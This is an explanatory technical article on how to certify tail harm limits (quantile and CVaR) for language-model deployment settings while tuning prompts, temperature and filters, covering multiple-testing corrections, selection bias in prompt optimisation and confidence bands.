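# Certifying the worst harms of a language model while choosing its prompt, temperature and filter for helpfulness

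## What is chosen, what is promised, and the terms needed

A company that builds a product on a large language model usually leaves the model unchanged and adjusts the settings around it. It writes a system prompt, the instructions that the software places before every user message. It sets the sampling temperature, which controls how randomly the model chooses each next word. It may add an output filter, typically a classifier that rates each reply and replaces it with a refusal if the rating passes a threshold. A configuration is one full choice of these settings for a fixed model. Configurations of the same model can differ a good deal in how useful and how harmful their replies are, and the deployer wants the most useful one whose worst replies are still tolerable. Statistical methods introduced since 2021 let the deployer make this choice with a guarantee about harm, using a finite sample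 of prompts and no assumptions about how the model works inside.

*Auto-Tuning Safety Guardrails for Black-Box Large Language Models* (Abdulkadir, 2025) carried out a small version of the task without any guarantee. It tested Mistral-7B-Instruct, a small open model, with every combination of four optional safety instructions and three filter modes, for a total of 48 configurations. A classifier then rated the replies to 50 malware requests, 50 jailbreak attempts (prompts that try to get a model to ignore its safety rules) and 50 harmless requests. On the harmless requests, the classifier flagged 42 percent of replies with no safeguards and 16 percent under one of the combinations. But 16 percent is only eight of 50 replies, with a 95 percent confidence interval of about 7 to 29 percent. Picking a low figure out of 48 also biases the estimate downward.

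Suppose a team has 5 system prompts, 4 temperatures and 10 filter thresholds, which give 5 × 4 × 10 = 200 configurations. It also has 4,000 calibration prompts, sampled from the traffic the product will meet, and one scored reply to each of them under each configuration, or 800,000 scores in total. Because the filter acts on finished replies, the team can pass one reply through all ten thresholds, so it needs only 20 × 4,000 = 80,000 generations, one for each calibration prompt under each of the 20 combinations of system prompt and temperature. The team requires at least 95 percent of replies to have a harm score of at most 0.10, and it accepts a 5 percent chance that the guarantee turns out false. *Prompt Risk Control* (Zollo, Morrill and colleagues, 2024) illustrates its method with a similar requirement, in which an organisation with 25 candidate prompts wants 95 percent confidence that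 at least 92.5 percent of replies have a toxicity score below 0.05.

### Scores and tails

A harm score is a number from 0 to 1 for one reply, with higher numbers meaning more harm. It can come from human raters, a second language model acting as judge, or a classifier. *Conformal Tail Risk Control for Large Language Model Alignment* (2025) uses toxicity ratings of replies from LLaMA 2 7B, and keeps human and machine scores separate because they may disagree. A guarantee covers only the score it was computed from, so it is of little use if that score measures harm poorly. In Abdulkadir's experiment, the "mild" filter replaced every reply that the classifier rated at least 50 percent likely to be harmful. Yet with no safety instructions in place, the same classifier still counted 90 percent of the jailbreak exchanges as harmful after filtering. The classifier probably reads the prompt and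 reply together and reacts to the prompt even when the reply is a stock refusal. That would make it unsuitable for certification, which needs a score that rates the reply.

The helpfulness score is whatever the team wants to maximize among configurations that meet the harm limit, such as the average rating from a model trained on human preferences. The method does not guarantee any particular level of helpfulness.

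A harm limit needs one number per configuration, so the team must summarise thousands of scores. Averages are the usual summary, and they hide rare bad replies. Two alternatives from finance look at the upper end of the distribution. Write F(x) for the share of a configuration's replies that score at most x, and choose a level β such as 0.95. Snell, Zollo and colleagues (2022), in *Quantile Risk Control*, use these definitions:

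- The upper quantile, or value at risk (VaR), is the smallest x for which F(x) ≥ β. In symbols it is F⁻¹(β).
- The conditional value at risk (CVaR) is the average score over the worst share 1 − β of replies. In symbols it is 1/(1 − β) times the integral of F⁻¹(p) for p from β to 1.

The harm limit, α, is the largest value of the chosen measure that the deployer accepts. The β-quantile is at most α exactly when at least a share β of replies score at most α. The team's requirement is therefore a limit of α = 0.10 on the quantile at β = 0.95. A CVaR limit of 0.10 at the same β is stricter, because CVaR averages scores at or above the quantile and so is never smaller than it.

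Ten invented scores for each of two configurations make the difference visible. Treat the ten as the whole distribution, each with weight one tenth.

| | Configuration A | Configuration B |
|---|---|---|
| Harm scores, sorted | 0.06, 0.07, 0.07, 0.08, 0.08, 0.08, 0.09, 0.09, 0.09, 0.09 | 0.00, 0.00, 0.00, 0.01, 0.01, 0.01, 0.01, 0.02, 0.04, 0.70 |
| Mean | 0.08 | 0.08 |
| Quantile, β = 0.90 | 0.09 | 0.04 |
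| CVaR, β = 0.90 | 0.09 | 0.70 |
| Quantile, β = 0.95 | 0.09 | 0.70 |

The two configurations have equal means. A's replies are all mildly unpleasant, while nine in ten of B's are nearly clean and the tenth is very bad. At β = 0.90, B looks safer by the quantile, which is 0.04 because nine of its ten replies score 0.04 or less. The tenth reply's score could rise from 0.70 to 1.00 without changing the quantile. CVaR at the same level is 0.70 for B and 0.09 for A. At β = 0.95, B's quantile is also 0.70, so B fails the limit of 0.10 while A passes. The level β therefore matters as much as the choice of measure, and a deployer who uses quantiles needs to estimate how rare the worst replies are.

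When the level β falls partway through the probability of a single score, the integral in the definition of CVaR counts only part of that probability. For B at β = 0.85, the worst 15 percent is all of the worst reply and half of the second worst, which gives (0.10 × 0.70 + 0.05 × 0.04) / 0.15 = 0.48. This happens often in language model deployments, because a filter turns many different replies into the same refusal with the same score. *Conditional value-at-risk for general loss distributions* derives the properties of CVaR for distributions in which a single score can have positive probability.

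The gap between mean and tail also appears in measured systems. Farzaneh and Simeone (2026), in *Statistically Valid Post-Training Hyperparameter Selection From Tuning to Guarantees*, tuned a scheduler that decides the order in which a wireless base station sends data packets. When they certified configurations on mean delay, with a limit of 10 milliseconds, the chosen scheduler kept its mean delay under the limit, but its 0.9 quantile exceeded it. When they certified on the 0.9 quantile instead, it stayed under the limit, and the mean delay happened to be lower too.

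Suppose the team's product sends a million replies. A configuration that exactly meets the quantile limit sends 50,000 replies that score above 0.10, with no restriction on how far above. Under a CVaR limit of 0.10 at β = 0.95, the worst 50,000 replies average at most 0.10, so at most 5,000 of them could score 1.0. That is still a lot of very harmful replies if 1.0 means something like working instructions for a weapon. Tail measures suit harms that a deployer can tolerate at a low rate, but a sample of 4,000 prompts is unsuitable for harms that must essentially never happen.

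### The promise

Write R(λ) for the tail measure of configuration λ. A certification procedure takes the calibration data and returns a certified set, the configurations that it declares to meet the harm limit. The promise is:

P( R(λ) ≤ α for every configuration λ in the certified set ) ≥ 1 − δ

The error rate δ is 0.05 in the example, and the probability is over the draw of the calibration data. R(λ) is a fixed, unknown number, but the certified set varies with the sample. If the team repeated the exercise many times, with 4,000 fresh prompts each time, at most 5 percent of the repetitions would produce a set containing any configuration that breaks the limit. The 95 percent describes the procedure, because the particular set the team holds either contains such a configuration or doesn't.

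The promise covers all members of the set together, so it holds for whichever member the team picks, by any rule. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Learn then Test*, point out that the rule may even reuse the same data. The team can therefore measure helpfulness on the same 4,000 prompts and deploy the most helpful certified configuration. The promise does not cover that configuration's measured helpfulness, which will tend to be a little too high.

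The set may also be empty. An empty set satisfies the promise because it contains no configuration that breaks the limit, and Angelopoulos and colleagues treat this outcome as an abstention. A procedure that never certifies anything therefore has an error rate of zero, so a low error rate alone doesn't make a procedure good. It is more useful to compare procedures with the same δ by how many good configurations they certify and how helpful the best of those is.

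The example uses 5 percent for two different quantities. The share 1 − β = 0.05 is the proportion of replies that may score above 0.10 even when the configuration meets the limit. The error rate δ = 0.05 is the chance that the calibration sample was misleading and the certified set contains a configuration that breaks the limit.

Neither number is a probability for a particular user. Suppose that 4 percent of all prompts concern one topic, such as self-harm, and that the deployed configuration gives replies scoring above 0.10 to all of those prompts and to no others. Then 96 percent of replies are within the limit and the configuration passes, but a user who asks only about that topic gets a reply over the limit every time. Farzaneh and Simeone note more generally that the guarantee does not imply uniform performance across conditions, or that the selected configuration is the best available.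 A deployer who cares about one group of users or one topic has to sample prompts from that group or topic and set a separate limit for it.

The promise also does not bound the risk of a given prompt, which is a separate problem with its own literature. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026) fixes one prompt and bounds, from above and below, the probability that random sampling yields a harmful reply to it. Models with safety training give such replies so rarely that plain sampling typically leaves the lower bound at zero, and the paper steers generation towards harmful outputs to get a better one. The resulting bounds apply only to the chosen prompt.

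### Safety as a hypothesis test

The team cannot get the guarantee by keeping every configuration with at most 200 of its 4,000 replies (5 percent) above 0.10 and deploying the most helpful of those. Laufer-Goldshtein, Fisch and colleagues (2022), in *Efficiently Controlling Multiple Risks with Pareto Testing*, warn that if this constrained optimisation is solved directly on the calibration data, the true risk may exceed the limit with high probability. For example, a configuration that sends 5.1 percent of its replies above 0.10 breaks the limit, but on a binomial calculation it will show 200 or fewer such replies in about 40 percent of samples.

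For each configuration λ, Angelopoulos and colleagues take as the null hypothesis that the configuration breaks the limit, or R(λ) > α. A null hypothesis is the claim that stands until the data provide strong evidence against it. For the team, this one means that more than 5 percent of the configuration's replies score above 0.10. Rejecting the null hypothesis certifies the configuration. Failing to reject it leaves the question open, because a safe configuration may be too close to the limit for 4,000 prompts to establish that it is safe.

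The evidence in each test is a p-value, a statistic computed from the calibration data. When the configuration breaks the limit, the p-value falls at or below any level u with probability at most u. If a team tests a single configuration that breaks the limit and certifies it whenever its p-value is at most 0.05, the team will therefore wrongly certify it at most 5 percent of the time. These probabilities are calculated assuming that the configuration breaks the limit, so a p-value of 0.03 does not mean there is a 3 percent probability that the configuration is unsafe, although people often read it that way.

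If all 200 configurations were slightly over the limit and the team tested each at level 0.05, it could expect up to ten false certifications. The team therefore needs to control the family-wise error rate (FWER), the probability that at least one configuration declared safe breaks the limit. Angelopoulos and colleagues require the correction for multiple testing to work even when the p-values depend on one another, as they do here because all 200 configurations answer the same 4,000 prompts.

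The certified set contains a configuration that breaks the limit exactly when the procedure has rejected a true null hypothesis. If the procedure's family-wise error rate is at most δ, this happens with probability at most δ, which is what was promised. The argument doesn't depend on the form of R(λ), so it holds for a mean, a quantile or a CVaR. The remaining tasks are to turn harm scores into valid p-values and to correct for the number of tests. Any method for computing valid p-values can be combined with any method of correction.

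### Where the methods come from

Statisticians have worked with family-wise error rates since the 1950s. Angelopoulos and colleagues first circulated *Learn then Test* in 2021. Earlier methods in the same line needed a single tuning parameter along which the risk moves in only one direction, and *Learn then Test* removed that restriction by using hypothesis tests. This helps with language models because system prompts have no natural order and harm need not rise with temperature. *Breaking the Safety-Capability Tradeoff* (2025) reports that one 32-billion-parameter model's harmfulness scores did not increase as the temperature went from 0.6 to 1.0. In 2022 Snell and colleagues extended these guarantees from the mean to quantile-based measures and, to their knowledge, were the first to bound CVaR without assumptions about the distribution. In the same year Laufer-Goldshtein and colleagues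 introduced Pareto testing. It uses one part of the data to find and order the Pareto frontier, the configurations for which no other is at least as good on both harm and helpfulness and better on one. It then uses the other part for fixed-sequence testing, which tests each configuration in that order at level δ and stops at the first failure. *Prompt Risk Control* (2023) applied the quantile guarantees to the choice of system prompts for chatbots. Farzaneh and Simeone's 2026 monograph combines these methods in one framework and adds e-values, nonnegative statistics whose expected value is at most 1 when the configuration breaks the limit, so that a large value is evidence of safety. In *Occupancy-based Quantile Risk Control* (2026), Shi, Xi and colleagues call the 2022 quantile bounds too conservative and offer tighter ones, though their rule for choosing a setting again assumes that losses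 never rise along the tuning parameter.

### Two conditions

The promise holds under two conditions. The calibration prompts must be independent draws from the distribution of prompts that the product will receive, and the replies must come from the model with exactly the settings that the team will deploy. Twenty consecutive messages from one conversation are not twenty independent draws. A certificate based on a public collection of jailbreak prompts applies to that collection, not to ordinary traffic. Even swapping the template around the user's message for a blank one changed harmfulness scores in *Breaking the Safety-Capability Tradeoff*. Zollo and colleagues note that the method also works for teams that reach a model through a provider's interface, as long as the provider does not change the model without telling them.

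## How picking the best of many configurations weakens a guarantee

Suppose the team ignores the family-wise error rate. It computes a valid p-value for each of its 200 configurations, keeps every configuration whose p-value is at most δ = 0.05, and deploys the most helpful of these. Each test has an error rate of at most 5 percent, but the error rate of the whole procedure can be anywhere from near 0 to near 100 percent. It depends on how many configurations are unsafe, how close they are to the limit, and how strongly their results are correlated.

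### From one test to many

If m configurations each barely exceed the harm limit, a test at level δ passes each one with probability almost exactly δ, the most a valid p-value allows. The family-wise error is then the probability that at least one of them passes.

If all m configurations respond identically to every prompt, testing all of them is the same as testing one, so the family-wise error is δ.

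Each configuration fails its test with probability 1 − δ. If the results are independent, all m fail with probability (1 − δ)^m, so at least one passes with probability 1 − (1 − δ)^m.

The family-wise error is at most mδ, however the configurations' results depend on one another. Let N be the number of unsafe configurations that pass. Expectations add even when events are dependent, so the expected value of N is mδ. Because N is a whole number, the probability that it is at least 1 cannot exceed its expected value. That probability is the family-wise error, and it equals mδ only if no two unsafe configurations ever pass on the same sample.

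At δ = 0.05 the three results are:

| Borderline-unsafe configurations (m) | Results coincide | Results independent | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| 5 | 5% | 23% | 25% |
| 20 | 5% | 64% | 100% |
| 48 | 5% | 91% | 100% |
| 200 | 5% | over 99.9% | 100% |

A somewhat stricter level for each test lowers the chance of a false claim, but that chance still grows with the number of tests. In an example from Farzaneh and Simeone, 50 independent tests at δ = 0.01 have a 39.5 percent chance of producing at least one false claim.

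The team's position lies between the second and third columns, because all 200 configurations answer the same prompts. A sample with few difficult prompts makes every configuration look safer. Two configurations that differ only in their filter threshold will fail on nearly the same prompts. Suppose each of two configurations scores above 0.10 on 5.5 percent of prompts, and both do so on 3 percent. The correlation between their results on a prompt is (0.03 − 0.055²) / (0.055 × 0.945), or about 0.5, as is the correlation between their total counts of prompts scoring above 0.10.

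Failures could be negatively correlated, for example if one system prompt fails only on medical questions and another only on questions about code. But when failures are this rare, two configurations that never fail on the same prompt have a correlation of only −0.06. The figure for independent results is therefore close to the worst the team is likely to face.

### Two hundred configurations, all slightly unsafe

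Now suppose the team keeps half of its prompts for another purpose and tests on the other 2,000, and that 5.5 percent of each configuration's replies are above 0.10. The limit is 5 percent, so all 200 configurations are unsafe and the correct certified set is empty. For each configuration, the number of replies above 0.10 in the sample follows a binomial distribution with mean 110 and standard deviation 10.2.

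A team that judges configurations by raw frequency keeps every one with at most 100 such replies. Each configuration has a 17.6 percent chance of meeting that standard, so about 35 of the 200 will look safe.

A 5 percent test is much stricter. A configuration exactly at the limit would show 83 or fewer replies above 0.10 in 4.2 percent of samples, and 84 or fewer in 5.3 percent, so the cut-off is 83. A configuration with a true rate of 5.5 percent passes with probability 0.35 percent. Across 200 such configurations, the expected number that pass is 0.71. If the results are independent, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − (1 − 0.0035)^200, or about 51 percent. The team would then deploy an unsafe configuration in about half of all samples, with a test result that appears to give 95 percent confidence in it.

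Correlation between configurations lowers that figure. The next table assumes the same correlation for every pair and uses a normal approximation for the two middle rows.

| Correlation between configurations | At least one of 200 passes, true rate barely above 5% | At least one of 200 passes, true rate 5.5% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | over 99.9% | 51% |
| 0.5 | 65% | 16% |
| 0.9 | 21% | 3% |
| 1 | 5% | 0.35% |

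The expected number of unsafe configurations that pass is 0.71 in every row of the last column. Correlation between their results changes only how the passes are distributed across samples. When all 200 configurations always get the same result, none pass in 99.65 percent of samples and all pass in the other 0.35 percent.

More data makes configurations that are clearly over the limit less likely to pass. With all 4,000 prompts, the cut-off becomes 177, the expected number of passes falls to 0.24, and the chance of at least one pass under independence falls from 51 to 21 percent. But a configuration with a true rate of 5.01 percent passes between 4 and 5 percent of the time with either sample. Such configurations are probably common among the ones a team cares about, since searching for the most helpful settings that still meet a limit tends to lead to settings near it.

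### The chance that the deployed configuration is unsafe

A family-wise error occurs when any unsafe configuration passes, but users encounter only the configuration that the team deploys. When all 200 configurations are unsafe, passing an unsafe configuration and deploying one are the same event. When only some are unsafe, deploying an unsafe configuration can be much less likely than passing one.

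Suppose 180 configurations are so safe that they almost always pass, and 20 are borderline-unsafe with independent results. On average one of the 20 passes, and at least one passes in 64 percent of samples. If the team picks at random from the roughly 181 configurations that pass, the chance of deploying an unsafe one is only about half a percent. But if the team picks the most helpful configuration that passes, and the 20 unsafe ones are the most helpful, it deploys an unsafe one whenever any of them passes, so the chance rises to 64 percent.

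In real deployments, more helpful configurations also tend to be more harmful. A filter with a high threshold refuses less often, so it lets through more complete answers but also more harmful ones. A permissive system prompt has the same effect. Ranking configurations by helpfulness therefore partly ranks them by harm, which makes the team more likely to choose one that passed the test despite being too harmful. The link isn't perfect, since a better-written system prompt can increase helpfulness and reduce harm. Family-wise control still protects the team, because it holds however the team chooses among the configurations.

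Laufer-Goldshtein and colleagues tested a choice with the same structure. They sped up BERT, a small language model from 2018, by skipping parts of its computation, and they wanted the setting that used the least computation while keeping the loss of accuracy under a limit. Settings that use less computation tend to lose more accuracy, much as more helpful configurations tend to be more harmful. The researchers had 6,480 settings and accepted an error rate of δ = 0.1. One uncorrected method chose the setting with the least computation among those whose measured loss was under the limit. Another, like the team's method here, tested each setting separately at level δ and chose the one with the least computation among those that passed. On QNLI, a task of judging whether a sentence answers a question, both methods broke the limit in more than 10 of 100 random splits of the data. Every method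 with a family-wise correction broke it in fewer than 10.

This is good evidence for the direction of the effect and weaker evidence for its size. The splits overlap heavily because each drew its 3,400 calibration examples from the same pool of about 5,500. The remaining examples also gave only a noisy estimate of each setting's true loss.

Farzaneh and Simeone report a starker contrast. They chose among 12 configurations of a classifier for images of clothing, with a limit of 20 percent on its error and δ = 0.2. Taking the configuration with the lowest measured error broke the limit in 53 percent of 100 trials, against 3 percent with a correction. The corrected procedure also took the lowest measured error, but only among the configurations it certified. Because a lower measured error always gives a lower p-value here, the two procedures pick the same configuration whenever the corrected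 one certifies anything. The whole gap must therefore come from trials in which the corrected procedure certified nothing. In the one run that they describe in full, with 10,000 calibration images, the best configuration had an error of 16.1 percent, about ten standard errors under the limit, so the 53 percent violation rate presumably reflects much smaller samples.

### Selection that nobody counts

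The m in these formulas has to count every configuration whose results could have led to its deployment, often far more than appear in a report's final table.

A team most easily loses count of its configurations when it rewrites prompts after seeing results. Suppose it runs its five system prompts, reads the worst replies, adds a sentence to deal with them, and tests the new version on the same 4,000 prompts. The new version's p-value is not valid, because it assumes that the configuration does not depend on the data. Adding one to m does not fix this, because the team could have written any number of other sentences if it had seen other failures. The guarantee covers any choice from the certified set, but not new configurations written from the calibration results.

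Choosing a prompt can cause overfitting even when the model's parameters stay fixed. Picking the prompt that agrees best with a labelled dataset favours prompts that did well on that dataset by chance, so the reported agreement is too high. *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (2026) addresses the belief, among social scientists who use language models to label text, that overfitting requires training the model.

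Leaving failed candidates out of the report has a similar effect, and a reader cannot detect it from the report alone. Suppose the team tries 200 borderline-unsafe configurations, describes only the five with the lowest p-values, and corrects for five tests by requiring p-values of at most 0.05 / 5 = 0.01. If the results are independent, the chance that at least one of the 200 passes is 1 − 0.99^200, or 87 percent.

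The team can also select the harm classifier and the level β. With three candidate classifiers, two candidate levels and 200 configurations, it has 3 × 2 × 200 = 1,200 hypotheses, even if it reports on only one classifier and one level. If it chooses the classifier under which its favourite configuration passes, it has probably chosen the most lenient one.

A team can sometimes choose the harm limit α after seeing the data. With a single configuration and a fixed β, it may report the smallest limit that the configuration's test would have passed, because that number is an upper confidence bound on the quantile. If the team chose the configuration from 200, it needs bounds that hold for all 200 at once. Fixed-sequence testing does not supply them in general, so a team that uses it should fix α beforehand. A team that sets the limit at 0.10, sees every configuration fail, and raises it to 0.15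 may still be able to make a valid statistical statement, but the limit no longer reflects what the team considered tolerable.

A team may also choose the error rate δ after seeing the data, for example by getting a p-value of 0.08 and then announcing 90 percent confidence. Farzaneh and Simeone point out that this form of p-hacking breaks guarantees based on p-values but not those based on e-values.

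### A guardrail study with 48 configurations

Abdulkadir's December 2025 study, which used four optional safety instructions and three filter modes, is a useful case because it includes nearly everything needed to check how noisy its results are. It is a small, single-author master's project. Abdulkadir claims no guarantee and acknowledges that the confidence intervals are wide. The procedure probably resembles what many product teams do informally.

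A rate of 44 percent on malware requests, typical for the study, is 22 replies out of 50 and has a 95 percent confidence interval of roughly 30 to 59 percent. The study also ran a faster search, in which the optimisation program Optuna tried 24 configurations on only 10 prompts of each type. Four harmful replies out of ten give an interval of about 12 to 74 percent. Abdulkadir re-scored the best five configurations on the 50-prompt sets, and the top one matched or slightly beat the best of the full grid. Because the intervals are so wide, that agreement is weak evidence that the search found anything better than average.

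The two filters allow a direct check on the noise. The "mild" filter replaces replies with a harm probability of 0.5 or more, while the "strict" filter replaces only those at 0.8 or more, so "strict" blocks less despite its name. On the same replies, "strict" should never come out safer than "mild" or less safe than no filter.

| Malware requests rated harmful after filtering | No filter | "Mild" (0.5) | "Strict" (0.8) |
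|---|---|---|---|
| No safety instructions | 48% | 44% | 38% |
| First jailbreak instruction only | 50% | 46% | 52% |

In the table, "strict" scored six points better than "mild" with no safety instructions, but two points worse than no filter with the first jailbreak instruction alone. This is probably because the model wrote new replies for each configuration at a temperature above zero, so each row compares different replies. The drop from 48 to 38 percent, which Abdulkadir cites as evidence that filtering helps, is five replies out of 50, about one standard error for the difference between two separate samples.

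Choosing the configuration with the lowest measured rate also tends to make that rate an underestimate. The study's lowest rate on harmless requests, 16 percent, came from one of the 16 configurations with the "mild" filter. Those 16 averaged 23 percent. If all of them had a true rate of 23 percent and were measured on independent samples of 50, the lowest measured rate would average about 13 percent, so luck alone could explain the 16 percent.

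With only 50 prompts, the study could not have certified the team's requirement for even one configuration. If 5 percent of replies are over the limit, the chance that a sample of 50 contains none of them is 0.95^50, or 7.7 percent. This is above the 5 percent significance level, so even a sample with no replies over the limit would not pass. Such a sample would need at least 59 prompts to pass, before any correction for trying 48 configurations.

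### How large the optimism is in practice

Several 2026 papers measure how much selection inflates scores when people or programs tune prompts. All of them measure average performance on ordinary tasks, so they apply to the team's problem only by analogy.

The most thorough paper on this effect is *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* by Hu and Tang (2026). They had Qwen models, a family of open models, rewrite their own instructions over many rounds. In each round the model proposed four rewrites, and the program kept the best one if it beat the current instruction on a small selection set that it reused throughout. Hu and Tang then scored the final instruction on 600 held-out items. In a study with hypotheses fixed beforehand, they tested four combinations of model and task, with eight runs of each. The final selection score was 13 to 20 points too high with a 16-item selection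 set and 1 to 5 points too high with a 256-item set.

They found the same problem in the validation scores of two published prompt optimisers. With 16 validation items, GEPA's estimated gain on a question-classification task was 38.8 points, but the real gain was 19.2. On a set of banking queries, its estimated gain was 18.8 points and the real gain was 1.2. MIPROv2, also with 16 items, returned prompts for the banking queries that were 1.6 points worse than the starting prompt, although the estimated gain from its validation scores was 5 points.

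Hu and Tang also give a formula for the effect in a single round on fresh data. The measured gain of the best of K candidates overstates its true gain, on average, by

(1 − h²) × σ × κ

Here σ is the standard deviation of the candidates' measured scores within the round, h² is the share of that variance that reflects real differences, and κ is the expected maximum of K independent standard normal variables, which is 1.03 for four candidates and 1.77 for sixteen. If the candidates are truly equal, h² is zero and the winner's entire lead is luck. The formula also explains why small selection sets increase the part of the lead that is due to luck. They make each score noisier, and they allow more candidates for the same budget. In GEPA's longer runs, the version with 16 validation items accumulated 91 programs, compared with nine for the version with 256.

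Their data also indicate how correlated real candidates are: between 40 and 56 percent of the noise variance in the measured gains was common to all the rewrites in a round. Some of this shared variance comes from comparing every rewrite with the same current instruction, so the range is only a rough estimate for the team's 200 configurations. It still suggests that the 0.5 row of the earlier table is a more realistic guide than either extreme.

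The gap is smaller where the search is short. Mitra and Mahmud (2026), in *Beyond Aggregate Accuracy*, had GPT-5 revise prompts for two smaller models, for at most three rounds, with validation sets of 14 to 32 items. Over 17 runs that returned an edited prompt, accuracy rose by an average of 7.9 points on validation items and 5.2 points on held-out tests. Twelve runs improved on validation, but three of those got worse on the test. Selection explains only part of this gap, because GPT-5 also saw validation items as feedback. The gap widens when the judge's scores are random. *Reflective Prompt Optimization of a Deep-Research Agent* (2026) acknowledges that it picked its best prompt on 24 tasks scored by a judge whose ratings vary from run to run, and that the winning score is therefore inflated by an amount it did not measure.

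Measuring the gain on fresh data removes the bias from selection, but the estimate remains noisy. When Hu and Tang scored the starting and current instructions on 64 items that the loop had never used for selection, the reported gain was right on average, but a single estimate was typically off by about 6 points. *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation* (2026) also evaluates tuned systems on items that the tuner never sees. It splits these items repeatedly, using one part to weight the candidates and the other to measure the result.

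The team's sample is much larger than any of these, so its optimism amounts to fewer percentage points. For 200 equal configurations, κ is about 2.75, and the standard error of a rate near 5.5 percent is 0.51 points on 2,000 prompts. If the results were independent, the measured rate of the best-looking configuration would be about 1.4 points below its true rate. That is much less than the 13 to 20 points in the smallest loops, but it is enough to make a true rate of 5.5 percent look like 4.1 percent, which is under the 5 percent limit.

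## Testing the harm tail of a single configuration

Every correction for selection starts from a valid test of each configuration on its own. Suppose the team has fixed one configuration in advance and scored its replies to 2,000 calibration prompts, keeping the other 2,000 for exploration. A quantile limit can be tested exactly with a count. A CVaR limit is harder to test because a few severe replies missing from the sample can change the answer. Methods differ widely in how much they allow for this.

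### Counting replies above the limit

Because the quantile limit allows at most 5 percent of replies to score above 0.10, the test needs one number from the data, the count S of calibration replies above 0.10. This count follows a binomial distribution with n = 2,000 trials, and low counts are evidence of safety. Among unsafe configurations, low counts are most likely when the true share above 0.10 is barely over 5 percent, so the p-value uses that borderline case:

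p = P( Binomial(n, 1 − β) ≤ S )

Farzaneh and Simeone give this as the exact p-value for any loss that is either 0 or 1. Here the loss is 1 if a reply exceeds the limit and 0 otherwise.

At the 5 percent level, this formula gives the cut-off of 83 replies (4.15 percent) already used for 2,000 prompts. A count of 70 gives a p-value of about 0.0008. A configuration passes in about two-thirds of samples if its true share is 4 percent, and in about 95 percent of samples if its true share is 3.5 percent.

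The same test can be expressed as a confidence bound. With the 2,000 scores sorted from lowest to highest, at most 83 exceed 0.10 exactly when the 1,917th score is at most 0.10, so the 1,917th score is a 95 percent upper confidence bound on the quantile. The test requires no assumption about the shape of the score distribution and remains valid when scores are tied.

The exact calculation is worth using because Hoeffding's inequality, a general bound for averages of scores between 0 and 1, gives a much larger p-value. When S/n is below 0.05, that p-value is exp(−2n(0.05 − S/n)²). For 70 replies above the limit of 0.10, it is 0.41, compared with 0.0008 from the exact calculation. A team using Hoeffding's inequality could pass a configuration only if 45 or fewer replies were above the limit, so a configuration with a true share of 3 percent would almost always fail.

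### Bounding CVaR with a band around the whole distribution

CVaR depends on how far the worst replies exceed the quantile, so counting them is not enough. One approach, which Snell and colleagues build on, is to bound the whole distribution of scores and compute the largest CVaR that the bound allows. If a curve G lies at or below the true distribution function F everywhere, then every quantile of G is at least as large as the same quantile of F, so the CVaR of G is at least the CVaR of F.

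The simplest such curve comes from the Dvoretzky-Kiefer-Wolfowitz (DKW) inequality. Write F̂(x) for the share of calibration scores that are at most x. With probability at least 1 − δ, and for all x at once,

F(x) ≥ F̂(x) − ε, where ε = √( ln(1/δ) / 2n )

For n = 2,000 and δ = 0.05, ε is 0.027. Lowering the curve by ε means that the sample no longer limits the top 2.7 percent of the distribution, so the calculation must give that part the maximum score of 1. The bound becomes

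CVaR ≤ 1/(1 − β) × [ ε + integral of F̂⁻¹(p) for p from β + ε to 1 ]

CVaR is the average harm of the worst 5 percent of replies, and 2.7 of those 5 percentage points, about 55 percent of the tail, now count as maximally harmful. The bound would therefore be 0.55 even if all 2,000 replies scored zero. With this method, a configuration whose replies all scored zero would need about 60,000 prompts to pass a CVaR limit of 0.10.

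The band's weakness is that it has the same width everywhere, even though sampling error varies. With 2,000 prompts, the standard error of F̂ is about 0.011 at the median but only 0.0007 where F is 0.999. A Berk-Jones band is narrower where sampling error is smaller. If the scores have a continuous distribution, the value of F at the i-th smallest score follows a Beta(i, n − i + 1) distribution, whatever F is. For each i, the band sets a floor b_i that this value falls below with a small probability s. This probability is the same for every i and is computed numerically as the largest s for which all the floors hold together with probability 1 − δ. If some scores are tied, the floors are still valid but slightly conservative.

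Snell and colleagues' truncated version drops the floors that don't affect the quantiles of interest. For example, CVaR at β = 0.95 depends only on the highest scores. Because fewer floors have to hold at once, s can be larger and each remaining floor tighter.

A cruder version of the truncated band needs no special software. It uses only the top 70 of the 2,000 scores and gives each floor an error probability of 0.05/70. These probabilities sum to 0.05, so all 70 floors hold together with probability at least 95 percent. The floor at the highest score is (0.05/70)^(1/2000), or 0.9964, so only the top 0.36 percent of the distribution counts at the maximum score. That is 7 percent of the worst 5 percent, instead of 55 percent. For a sample of all zeros, the CVaR bound falls from 0.55 to 0.07. The truncated Berk-Jones band does at least as well, because it accounts for the dependence between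 the floors.

Snell and colleagues measured the difference on an image-labelling task with 500 calibration examples and β = 0.90, correcting for a choice among 500 thresholds. They report these average guarantees on CVaR:

| Band | Guaranteed CVaR | CVaR on test data |
|---|---|---|
| Kolmogorov-Smirnov (equal width, like DKW) | 0.971 | 0.228 |
| Berk-Jones | 0.453 | 0.208 |
| Truncated Berk-Jones | 0.419 | 0.207 |

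The first row depends almost entirely on the sample size. With an error rate of 0.05/500 for each threshold, the DKW width is 0.096, which gives 96 percent of the worst tenth a score of 1 regardless of the data.

Even with the best band, the guarantee was twice the measured value, and no CVaR guarantee failed in 1,000 trials, although the method allows 5 percent to fail. The guarantees are this conservative partly because of the correction for 500 thresholds. They are also conservative because, as *Conformal Tail Risk Control for Large Language Model Alignment* points out, a band protects every weighted average of quantiles at the same time, so its coverage for any single one is typically well above 1 − δ.

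### Turning CVaR into an average

A different approach reduces the problem to bounding a mean, for which statisticians have sharper tools. Let L be the harm score of a random reply, and write (L − t)₊ for the amount by which it exceeds a threshold t, or zero if it does not. The Rockafellar-Uryasev formula states that for every t,

CVaR ≤ t + E[(L − t)₊] / (1 − β)

with equality when t is the β-quantile. The inequality is easy to see. The average of the worst 5 percent of scores is t plus the average of L − t over those replies. Replacing L − t by its positive part, and adding in the positive parts of all other replies, can only increase the total.

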